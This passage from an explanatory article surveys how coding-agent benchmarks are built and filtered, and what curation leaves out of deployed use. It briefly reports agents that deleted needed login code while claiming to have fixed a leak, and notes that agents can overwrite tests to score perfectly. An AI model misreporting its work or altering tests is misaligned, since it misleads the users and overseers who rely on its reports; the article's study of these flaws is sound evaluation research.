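Programmers edit the code themselves as well as sending messages to the agent. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found code changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, tests what happens when a user edits the code while the agent is working on it.

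Tan and colleagues first ran three models on each task to find the code that matters for the solution. Another agent then wrote a plausible edit to that code, about seven lines long, that conflicts with the task. The researchers kept an edit only if the developers' fix passed the tests without it and failed with it. When the agent being tested reaches the relevant code, the edit appears along with a message from the user. This can happen up to three times.

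On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, conflicting user edits lowered the success rates of nine models by an average of 7.7 points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth. Helpful edits barely changed success rates, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop. In 63.3% of the failures examined, the user's conflicting code remained at the end.

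The edits sometimes lowered strong models' scores on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 68% of 25 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with or without the edits, but its solve rate on 25 DeepSWE tasks fell from 56% to 46%.

SWE-Touch is a stress test, and the 59.0% doesn't indicate how often users sabotage their own task. Most real edits are presumably meant to help. It is also debatable whether keeping the user's code is always a mistake. A developer who makes the same change three times may well want it, and a sensible colleague would ask them. The agents in SWE-Touch can work only through a command line and cannot ask the user, so a cautious agent has to guess whether to follow the original request or the latest edit.

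## What does curation remove?

Curation removes requests that are vague, hard to grade, hard to repeat or easy for current models, and requests that reviewers judge differently. Each filter prevents a scoring error. But people make all these kinds of requests to deployed agents, so a curated benchmark tests an agent on only a selected part of its work.

| Filter | Error it prevents | What it removes from deployed use |
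|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Agents fail because nobody told them a requirement | Underspecified requests, and the need to ask questions |
| Automatic checkability | Grades vary from one grader to another | Plans, explanations, designs and other open-ended work |
| Reproducibility | Scores move because a website or service changed | Live sites, private accounts and changing information |
| Difficulty | All strong agents get nearly the same score | Routine requests |
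| Reviewer agreement | The expected answer reflects one person's reading | Work on which competent people disagree |

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, as part of assessing serious risks. By 2024 it suspected that some tasks were impossible and that the benchmark therefore underestimated its models. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

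OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python. They first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that the company's engineers had labeled by hand. They then reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench's 2,294, with three developers rating each task separately. They answered two main questions:

- Is the issue description so underspecified that it would be unfair to test agents on it?
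- Would the fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions?

The reviewers answered each question on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant OpenAI should discard the task. They also estimated how long the fix would take a developer and could report any other major problem. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single reviewer could remove a task.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. That left about 540, and OpenAI chose 500 of them. It included as many tasks expected to take over an hour as possible and picked the rest at random.

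GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents' scores also rose among tasks estimated to take similar amounts of time, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. An easier mix of tasks could still explain part of the overall increase.

The review also removed most of the long tasks, though nobody intended this. Reviewers expected about 22% of the original sample, or 377 tasks, to take an hour or more. Only 45 of the final 500 are that long. If no other long tasks passed the filters, then the filters removed 88% of the long tasks and 63% of the short ones. A larger change involves more decisions, so its description is more likely to leave something out, and its tests are more likely to depend on choices the original developer made.

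### Putting vague requests back

Removing vague tasks makes scores fairer, because no agent can reliably meet a requirement that nobody has told it about. But this also removes the tasks that could show whether an agent notices when something has been left out. Missing information caused some of the misalignment that Tang and colleagues found in real coding sessions.

Most SWE-bench tasks with vague descriptions also had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 61.1% had unfair tests, so it removed at most 7.2% for vagueness alone. When an issue allows several solutions, tests written for one of them tend to reject the others. To keep the vague issues, OpenAI would have had to write new tests for most of them.

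Vijayvargiya and colleagues created Ambig-SWE by shortening the issues in SWE-bench Verified to make them vague. They didn't use the vague issues that OpenAI had filtered out, because those have no complete version for comparison. Their first experiment required agents to ask questions and showed that asking helps.

A second experiment tested whether agents ask questions when appropriate. Each model received either a full issue or a shortened one. One prompt said only that the model could ask if anything was unclear, while another said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

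| Model | Short issue, neutral prompt | Full issue, neutral prompt | Short issue, strong prompt | Full issue, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ideal agent would ask about every short issue and none of the full ones. With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 came fairly close. Llama asked questions at about the same rate for both kinds of issue, and Qwen never asked. Yet Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4 perform similarly on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, so a benchmark of clear issues would not show this difference. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may have missed some that agents asked after exploring the code.

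Newer models also do much worse with incomplete instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench and made six less complete versions of each. These obscure or omit the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times per task. With full instructions, the average success rate was 76.5%.

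| Affected information | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

These scores also show why curators remove vague tasks. The verifiers still enforced the original requirements, including those the agent never saw. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but always broke at least one of them. Agents that stopped to ask for help got no reply. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal.

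The results still matter for choosing a model, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions but ranked fourth and fifth out of five when averaged over the incomplete versions. The harness also affected how often agents asked questions, from about 10% of runs with incomplete instructions in three harnesses to 26.6% in NullClaw.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to ask for clarification or refuse. There were few of them, and they would have needed a person to take part. A benchmark that includes such tasks fairly needs someone to answer the agent, which costs money.

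### Requests that a program can't check

Programs grade cheaply and consistently, but only when the results are in a form they can check. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 362 questions about collections of real workplace documents, and every answer is a single number. This removes disputes about grading but leaves out much of what an analyst might do with the documents, such as writing a memo or recommending a decision.

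An invented example shows how this can distort a score. Suppose a program can check 60% of the requests users make. An agent succeeds on 80% of those and 40% of the rest. A benchmark with only checkable tasks reports 80%, but the true success rate is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

The error is the share of requests left out times the difference between the two success rates, or 0.4 × 40 = 16 percentage points. If the agent did better on the requests that programs can't check, the benchmark would underestimate its overall success rate instead.

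The benchmark can also rank agents in the wrong order. A second agent that succeeds on 75% of the checkable requests and 60% of the rest would score five points lower than the first, even though its success rate across all requests would be 69%, five points higher than the first agent's.

People have to grade a sample of the requests that curation removes, or use a model judge whose accuracy people have tested, because adding more checkable tasks won't measure the success rate on those requests.

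Curators can also lose part of a task by checking only what is easy to check. Hua and colleagues found this in all three knowledge-work benchmarks they examined. They recommend asking where each unchecked requirement comes from. If the task or the benchmark's own claims include it, the verifier has a gap to fix. If it comes only from the wider workflow, such as a manager's sign-off, leaving it unchecked limits what the score can show.

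Some of these gaps are easy to close. In the APEX-SWE task on uploading user records, three scripts that altered the data passed all six original tests, but one additional test caught all three.

### Environments that stay the same

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommends freezing a benchmark's environment at release. Otherwise, later changes can break tasks. By 2025, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered the best open-source agent's measured success rate on that section by 28 percentage points.

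People often want help with things that change, such as ticket prices, free appointments or a document that colleagues are editing. A stored answer may be wrong by the next day, so these requests are easy to leave out. Designers can keep some of them by scripting the same changes for every agent, as OSWorld 2.0 does with messages that arrive during a task.

Freezing an environment also means deciding what goes into it. AGORA gives the agent only the document collection for the question's field, such as law or finance. When Guo and colleagues made agents search all eight collections together, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5%. In real work, an agent may have to find the right collection itself.

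### Keeping the tasks that models fail

BrowseComp tests how well agents do research on the web, using 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to verify. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard, and BrowseComp's creators confirmed that existing models couldn't solve them. They tested ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research.

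A score on a test that keeps only hard questions doesn't measure how often an agent fails in deployed use. Suppose one model fails 5% of the questions people ask and another fails 50%. If each were tested only on questions it had failed, both would score about zero. A low BrowseComp score shows that there are hard questions the agent can't answer, but not how often users ask them.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of a milder difficulty filter, which discarded every AGORA question that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models all answered correctly. In June 2026, they reported how two other models did on 102 of the discarded questions.

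| Model | Discarded questions | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 50.0% |

If the filter had discarded as many questions as the benchmark kept, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored about 76% on the kept and discarded questions combined. The discarded questions were easy for models in general, not just for the three used as filters.

A knowledge test shows the same pattern. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used to select questions, scored 72.0% on all 2,665 questions and 59.0% on the 1,696 that remained after difficulty filtering, so it must have answered about 95% of the discarded questions correctly.

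Difficulty filtering has a good purpose, which is to tell strong models apart. *APEX-Accounting* kept only the hardest environments from a pool of 599 tasks because leading models scored high on the whole pool. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran models on 54 benchmarks and found that the best scores on 13 of them exceeded 90%. They then built a harder set, Harbor-Index, from the 6,627 tasks in those benchmarks:

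1. They kept 1,311 tasks that three leading models solved in no more than a third of 18 attempts.
2. A model reviewed whether each task was hard for a good reason and whether its verifier matched its instructions, which left 307.
3. Fourteen human reviewers reduced these to just over 110, and three senior reviewers chose 100.
4. Reviewers repaired faulty tasks and dropped those that stayed broken or became too easy, leaving 82.

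In September 2026, GPT-5.5 in Codex had the best result on Harbor-Index, at 28.0%. That score measures performance on about 1% of the original tasks, chosen partly because earlier models usually failed them.

Choosing tasks that models fail also selects broken tasks, because models fail those too. Shi and colleagues' reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one, the agent had to translate code into Rust, but the verifier accepted only one way of organizing the result. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns that some supposedly hard tasks become trivial once someone states their requirements clearly. For example, an agent might fail because it put a dollar sign in a field meant to hold only a number.

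*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) recommends that when every model fails a task, curators find out why before treating the task as a test of capability. They can then keep the task, repair it, exclude it or mark it as unresolved.

Removing easy tasks can also hide differences in efficiency. On the easiest tasks in the original 54 benchmarks, leading models used 42% as many tokens as weaker ones, compared with 61–86% on the harder half of the difficulty scale. The weaker models were still two to three times cheaper per attempt, because their tokens cost less. A company whose work is mostly routine might care more about this comparison than about which model solves the hardest tasks.

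### When reviewers disagree

OpenAI's rule for SWE-bench Verified let any one reviewer remove a task, which catches more bad tasks but also discards more good ones. If each reviewer independently flags 70% of bad tasks and 10% of good ones, three reviewers would remove about 97% of the bad tasks and 27% of the good ones.

| Rule for removing a task | Bad tasks removed | Good tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
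| At least one of three reviewers flags it | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of three reviewers flag it | 78% | 3% |

OpenAI acknowledged that its filtering was probably "overzealous", but it wanted to be confident in the remaining tasks. In 2026, it still found serious flaws in at least 82 of them. Real reviewers can share the same blind spots, so three reviews may catch fewer problems than they do in the invented figures.

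Graders can disagree about a task even when the task is good. GDPval's expert graders often disagreed, though they had the same profession and the same materials. If a user asks for a more persuasive presentation, competent reviewers may prefer different versions. A filter that requires agreement tends to remove this kind of work and keep tasks with one obvious answer.

### The case for careful curation

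A benchmark with a realistic mix of tasks is of little use if its verifiers pass agents that did nothing. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist groups its criteria under three headings:

- **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task is supposed to test. Developers should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and show that each task has a solution.
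- **Outcome validity** means that a passing result shows the agent did the task. Developers should check the quality of their tests, make answers hard to guess and measure the accuracy of any model judge.
- **Reporting** covers what developers disclose, including known flaws, their likely effect on scores, statistical uncertainty and the results of a trivial agent.

Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Some of the scoring errors were large.

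| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes impossible requests by doing nothing | A do-nothing agent scores 38%, above a GPT-4o agent's 35% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | Scores are about 31 points too high |
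| WebArena | The verifier accepts some empty answers and answers padded with irrelevant text | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

These findings are a strong reason to check tasks but a weaker reason to discard them, because better verifiers or better-protected test files could fix all four problems without making the requests less varied.

The checklist paper took this approach with CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. For one kind of attack, the original verifier looked for a command that makes a database pause but didn't check whether the command had run. The missing check inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. The revised benchmark has a corrected verifier and still includes that kind of attack.

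If curators can't repair a task, they can publish their reasons for removing it. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings for all the SWE-bench tasks they examined, so other researchers can study the vague issues that SWE-bench Verified leaves out. Similar records would be useful for benchmarks built from session logs, which also exclude requests that are unclear or hard to verify.

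## Do tasks built from real sessions close the gap?

Tasks built from real sessions close part of the gap. Researchers reconstruct them from logs of real people's sessions with an agent, so somebody did want the work done. To turn a log into a test, researchers have to rebuild the files, find a way to grade the result, and decide what to do with the user's later messages. Each of these steps drops or changes some of the original work.

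### How RealClawBench turns a log into a task

Lv and colleagues started with 450,766 logged calls from one organization's OpenClaw deployment. They grouped the calls into 110,170 sessions and kept the 76,155 in which the agent had tools. The table shows how these became 281 tasks.

| Stage | Number left | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | – |
| Cleaned | 40,713 | Automated messages, such as scheduled jobs and system templates |
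| High quality | 6,995 | Requests without a clear intent, secrets, duplicates, greetings, continuations of earlier work |
| Gradable | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions with no final state to check |
| Candidate tasks | 414 | Sessions for which they did not build a full task |
| Final tasks | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or unrepeatable tasks |

About one session in 271 became a task. The first step mostly removed text that no person had written, so it reduced realism only slightly. The quality filter matters more for realism because it removed 83% of what was left, including sessions that only continued earlier work. People often use agents to continue earlier work, but their messages in those sessions don't contain enough information on their own to build a test from.

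For each session they selected, the researchers did three things:

1. They rebuilt the workspace as it stood at the start, using the files, software and data formats that appeared in the log. If a task needed a private service, they made a stand-in for the service or dropped the task.
2. They rewrote the user's message so that it made sense on its own, removing private names and adding no hints.
3. They wrote a program to check the final files and output, and dropped tasks whose success was a matter of taste.

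A task can get through all this and still lose its subjective part. For the animated math lesson described earlier, the verifier makes seven checks, such as whether the script has valid syntax and at least six of the seven scenes. None of the checks renders the video, so a script could pass even if nobody could follow the animation.

### Repairing a leak in a login program

Another task involves login code for the workplace app Lark. When a login failed, the code copied Lark's raw error message into its own error message. Lark's message could contain a user's access token, which works like a temporary password. The agent had to pass the message through an existing cleaning function, `_sanitize_lark_error()`, without changing the rest of the login code.

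The verifier checks that the raw message is gone, that the main login functions are still there and that a failed login still raises an error. It also runs the tests and checks that the agent printed a required confirmation. Of 44 attempts, 18 passed.

In one successful run, GPT-5.5's first edit failed because the text it tried to replace didn't match the file. The agent reread the file, corrected its edit, ran all seven tests and printed the confirmation. Some other agents worked from a partial copy of the file, deleted essential login functions and reported that they had fixed the leak. Only inspecting the file would show that those reports were false.

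In a separate comparison on all 281 tasks, a model judge that saw only the agent's final output matched human verdicts 31.7% of the time, while a judge that also saw a record of the agent's actions matched them 81.5% of the time. This comparison tested model judges rather than the programs behind the leaderboard, but it shows that an agent's final output reveals little on its own.

Other agents made the right change but failed because they didn't print the confirmation. A developer might still have been happy with the repair. Lv and colleagues don't report how many of the 26 failures happened this way, so the pass rate could understate how often agents fixed the leak.

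### What the fidelity check can detect

Removing so many sessions could easily have distorted the mix of work, so Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the 76,155 original sessions on four features.

| Feature | JSD from the original sessions |
|---|---|
| Type of task | 0.029 bits |
| Number of user turns | 0.023 bits |
| Number of tools available | 0.045 bits |
| Number of tool calls | 0.023 bits |

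All four values are below 0.05 bits, which Lv and colleagues take as evidence that the filters preserved the shape of the original use. But a small JSD can hide a noticeable difference. If users split their requests 60/40 between two categories and a benchmark splits them 40/60, the JSD is only 0.029 bits, although a fifth of the tasks would have to move. In general, the total variation distance can be as large as

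TV ≤ √(2 ln 2 × JSD)

with the JSD in bits. A JSD of 0.05 bits therefore allows up to 26% of the tasks to be in the wrong category. The true share may be well below this limit.

The check also can't detect losses in features that nobody measured. Suppose half of all code-fixing requests are vague, and the filters remove them all. If the researchers then select enough precise requests to restore code fixing to its original share, the JSD for task type will be zero. The same could happen with difficulty, dependence on private services or user patience.

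Even a measured feature such as the number of user turns can mislead, because it describes the session that a task came from rather than the task itself. The agent being tested receives one rewritten instruction and has no user to talk to.

### Results in June 2026

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average pass rate over three runs of RealClawBench, at 65.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.0% and MiMo V2.5 Pro at 60.1%. Newer models have since come out. The top two differ by about two tasks, too few to establish which model is better. On 34 tasks built from later logs, GPT-5.5 scored 71.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.8%, but that set is also too small to establish which is better.

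Claude Opus 4.7 solved 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Some of its failures were therefore on tasks it could solve, but not every time, which matters because users usually ask only once.

### Keeping the developer's own words

Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe REAP, a system they built at Meta to turn the company's logs into tests. Each task in the resulting benchmark, Harvest, gives the agent a developer's request to Meta's coding assistant exactly as it was typed. For example, one developer wanted a new data type added everywhere a similar one was used, and pointed to an existing example to copy.

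Each request comes with the code change it led to, which reviewers approved and the company merged. To make sure the request and the change belong together, the researchers used only changes that came from a single conversation. For this first version, they also required the conversation to have only one user message.

Meta's search and build tools cover only recent versions of its code, so the benchmark can't use the code as it was on the day of the request. Each task instead starts from the current code with the original change undone, and the agent has to make the change again. As other developers edit the same code, fewer old changes can be undone cleanly, so the benchmark needs regular rebuilding. Rebuilding also supplies new tasks that existing models haven't seen.

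Meta's own software tests then determine whether the agent succeeded. Jha and colleagues use several checks to find requests and tests that work together:

- They remove requests that mention the finished change by its identifier, because the agent could look up the answer in the company's records. They also remove automated template messages.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 removes requests that tests can't grade, such as requests for an explanation. On a sample of 100 requests, it agreed with the human consensus 87% of the time.
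- An agent built on the same model decides whether each test depends on the changed code. It agreed with the human consensus on 86% of 50 cases. The two annotators had initially agreed with each other on only 70%, so this is a difficult judgment for people too.
- The researchers run each remaining test three times with the change undone and keep it only if the third run fails. The first two runs are there to absorb temporary faults in the testing system, which could otherwise pass for real failures.

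These checks reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. In April 2026, five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about one percentage point of it, so Jha and colleagues treat the three as tied.

Scores on these tasks are lower than one might expect. In every session, a developer sent a single message and later merged a change containing the assistant's code, which suggests that an agent could do the work. But some developers may have finished the job by hand. An agent may also lack files that the developer had changed but not yet saved to the shared code. The researchers hope to restore these files in future versions. The tests come from production, but they can still reject a valid solution or accept an incomplete one, and half of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

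Local conventions also affect how well agents do on these tasks. Meta's developers write files that explain these conventions and the local tools. Giving the files to an agent raised its solve rate by 6.4 points in a basic harness but didn't help in one that already had better tools for navigating the code.

Harvest preserves the wording of the requests it keeps, but those requests aren't a random sample. Jha and colleagues say the filters remove ambiguous requests, work on documentation or appearance, and sessions that never led to a merged change. They expect the remaining tasks to be cleaner and better specified than Meta's ordinary traffic.

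### Why researchers can't just replay a session

Many sessions have more than one user message, and the later ones respond to what a particular agent did. Suppose an agent commits its changes too early and the user tells it to undo the commit. If a new agent hasn't committed anything, the recorded reply doesn't make sense, and if it makes a different mistake, the recording contains no reply to that mistake.

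Harvest avoids this replay problem by using single-message sessions. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2026) presents another solution, a system called SessionFarmer that merges everything the user asked for into one instruction. SessionFarmer also joins separate sessions that served the same goal. In 87.6% of its tasks, the instruction depends on something the user said after the opening message.

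The researchers tested how much of the record a model needs to write a complete instruction. They compared its instructions with a separate list of everything the user had required. For work that spanned several sessions, instructions based on the opening message covered 26% of the requirements, those based on the first session covered 54%, and those based on the full record covered 75%. For work that took only one session, instructions based on the opening message covered 49%, and those based on the full record covered 78%.

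A small audit supports the method. Four engineers checked 28 tasks that SessionFarmer had built from their own team's work at a company. In all 52 reviews where they got as far as judging the instruction, they approved it.

However, a complete instruction doesn't resemble what people type. SessionFarmer's instructions average 374 words, almost twice as long as a SWE-bench issue and about twelve times as long as the average first message in the JetBrains sessions. Merging the messages also means the agent never has to deal with a correction or a change of mind.

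Grading is difficult too. In CropChat, SessionFarmer's public benchmark, 57.9% of the original code changes didn't touch any tests, so a model had to write them. SessionFarmer examined 30 tasks whose tests it had already revised. The revised tests rejected 34% of the GPT-5.6 Terra solutions that GPT-6 Astra judged correct and accepted 24% of those it judged incorrect. The error rates may be lower on tasks whose tests didn't need revision. In November 2026, the best result on CropChat's 242 tasks was 39.3%, by Kimi K3 in Codex.

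### Putting the user back

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the conversation by having a model play the user. They started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections, including SWE-chat, and looked for those with several real user messages, a public repository and substantial code changes by the agent. They then removed sessions that depended mainly on things like private credentials or a live service, which left 109 tasks, just under 1% of the original sessions.

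The agent starts with the real user's first message. The simulated user has a description of what the real user wanted and a list of conditions for sending each later message. After every agent turn, the simulated user can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to inspect something external. By default, it says nothing and lets the agent continue.

Before any agent attempts the task, a model writes a list of goals based on the session and the repository. Each goal has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A judge model marks each goal as met or unmet, and a run passes if the goals it meets have a combined weight of at least 0.85. If three goals had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, an agent that missed only the smallest would score 0.8 and fail.

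Freezing the goals in advance holds every agent to the same standard, but the standard isn't perfect. The original code change passed on only 78% of the 93 tasks that had a usable one. About 35% of the goals it missed concerned the process, such as explaining the cause of a bug before fixing it, which can't be checked from the final code alone.

Wu and colleagues also measure how much correcting the agent needed:

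User Correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge is a softer hint that something may be wrong. A session with one explicit correction and two nudges therefore scores 1.4. The table gives the results from June 2026, with two runs per task.

| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks passed in both runs | User Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
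| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Models that passed more often generally needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92. This is partly expected, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The amount of correction is most useful for comparing agents with similar pass rates, since a developer would prefer the one that needs less supervision.

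Four people compared pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time. The simulator's messages are evidently believable, but they can still be messages that the particular user would never have sent.

### Scripted messages or a model of the user's aims

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) tackles that problem. It argues that SWE-Together's simulator can choose when to send a message but must still follow the content and order of the recorded ones. SWE-WhatIf instead lists what the user wanted, along with what would satisfy each request and what prompted it. After each agent turn, a model checks the agent's work against the list, updates the list and writes a reply in the user's style. If the real user complained about an early commit, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits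 too early.

Kim and colleagues compared the two simulators on 89 recorded sessions. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. A faithful simulated user should have an easier time with the second agent. The second agent did better in 66.3% of the comparisons with SWE-WhatIf and 55.6% with SWE-Together's simulator, where 50% would mean no difference. The 55.6% result was too close to 50% to rule out chance.

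The two simulators also made different mistakes. The table shows the share of replays in which each mistake occurred at least once, as labeled by a language model.

| Simulated user's mistake | SWE-Together | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue where the real user stepped in | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| Left out a request that still applied | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| Asked for work that the real user never requested | 44.9% | 52.2% |
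| Made a request too early | 12.9% | 33.1% |

SWE-WhatIf's simulated user reacts much more readily, but it is also more demanding. Its advantage in the replay test depends partly on the scoring, which multiplies the share of goals the agent met by

(real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

where neither count includes the opening request. The formula rewards agents that need less steering. A simulated user that rarely speaks will send both agents a similar number of messages, so it has less chance to separate them. The two simulators were much closer at imitating the real user's next reply, with similarity ratings of 53.2 for SWE-WhatIf and 51.3 for SWE-Together out of 100.

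Users can also judge how well a simulation imitates them. Sixteen users of coding agents read simulated replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some thought the simulated user was too formal, and others thought it insisted on one point for too long.

Keeping or removing the conversation may affect which model ranks first. Kim and colleagues used SWE-WhatIf to rank five models on 58 tasks. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks where no request depended on something that happened during the work, but fourth on the 23 where at least one did. Each model attempted each task only once, so these rankings are uncertain. If they hold up, a benchmark that merges all of a user's messages into one instruction would favor some models over others.

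SWE-WhatIf still misses requests that the real user would have thought of only after seeing a different solution. It also treats anything the real user didn't object to as acceptable, although people sometimes put up with flaws or don't notice them.

### Starting from what companies need

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) builds tasks from companies' requirements instead of session logs. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies and cover six fields: human resources, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research. The researchers spent about a month with each company to learn how the work was done. They then agreed on which part to test, packaged it with its input files and a grading method, and revised the result over three or four rounds.

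The first description of a task often left out most of the difficulty. One company asked for a way to convert Word documents on clinical trials into structured data. Meetings revealed that the agent would also have to identify each trial's phases, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to form fields and check the constraints between them.

The researchers deliberately left some of this ambiguity in the tasks, along with work that depends on judgment. In one task, the agent must choose six of 24 applicants for an internship. Some criteria are factual, such as the length of earlier internships, but another is a passion for new technology. The grade depends on how well the agent's choices match the applicants the company actually selected for interviews.

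The best average score on the hiring tasks was 38.91 out of 100. For the internship task, picking six people at random would score about 25 if the company also chose six. The agents may have poor judgment, but another recruiter might also disagree with the company's choices. Comparing the agents' score with human recruiters' scores on the same tasks would help in interpreting it.

Lu and colleagues tested complete products as companies use them, and the results show how much the harness matters. The table lists Claude Opus 4.6's scores in April 2026.

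| Harness | Overall | Finance | Software | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64.41 | 70.35 | 70.95 | 83.35 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | 67.10 | 64.77 | 88.09 |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 62.12 | 63.07 | 88.09 |
| Codex | 53.45 | 45.99 | 54.74 | 79.00 |

The overall gap between Claude Code and Codex is 11 points, while repeated runs in Claude Code vary by only about two. The gap is largest in finance, where many tasks require long reports, and small in procurement. No harness was best for every model. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code, 47.59 in Codex and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot.

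Claude Opus 4.6 also graded many of the answers, and models can favor their own writing. This bias might inflate its scores relative to other models, but it can't easily explain an 11-point gap between two products running the same model. In a check of 1,000 grading decisions, the judge agreed with one human expert 85.0% of the time and with another 89.7% of the time, while the two experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time.

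### What is still missing

These benchmarks give up different parts of deployed use.

| Benchmark | Instruction | User during the task | Work that requires judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | Rewritten request | None | Removed |
| Harvest | Developer's exact words | None | Largely removed |
| SWE-Together | User's first message | Simulated | Limited |
| CropChat | Merged from the full record | None | Code quality only |
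| AlphaEval | Written with the company | None | Included |

Private services are among the first things lost when real sessions are turned into benchmark tasks. SWE-Together and SessionFarmer exclude tasks that depend on outside credentials, and RealClawBench sometimes replaces a service with a stand-in, which has the same gaps as any other simulation. Harvest can include more tasks that need private services because it runs inside Meta, where the agent can use many of the company's internal tools.

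Vague wording is hard to keep even when researchers want it. RealClawBench's rewriting adds the details an agent needs, while Harvest's filters remove many requests that lack them. Lv and colleagues could measure the effect of rewriting by giving the same agents the original and rewritten versions of each request and having people grade the results. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 65.8% success rate depended on the rewriting.

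All of these benchmarks also reflect particular groups of people. RealClawBench's users work for one organization, Harvest's users work for Meta, and SWE-Together's users chose to publish their sessions. AlphaEval covers more professions, but its mix of tasks depends on which companies took part, and nearly half of the tasks come from finance and procurement.

Some requests never appear in a log because people don't expect an agent to manage them. The rapid rise in day-long jobs among Codex users suggests there may be many. Some of those users probably had such jobs all along and did them themselves. A benchmark built from logs of late 2025 would have contained very few day-long jobs, just as agents were becoming good enough to attempt them.

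The filters can make this worse. When somebody does try a job that is too hard for the agent, the session is more likely to end without a merged change or a final state worth checking. Harvest excludes such sessions and RealClawBench excludes many of them, so the remaining tasks lean toward work that an earlier agent could do.

### What private logs prevent others from checking

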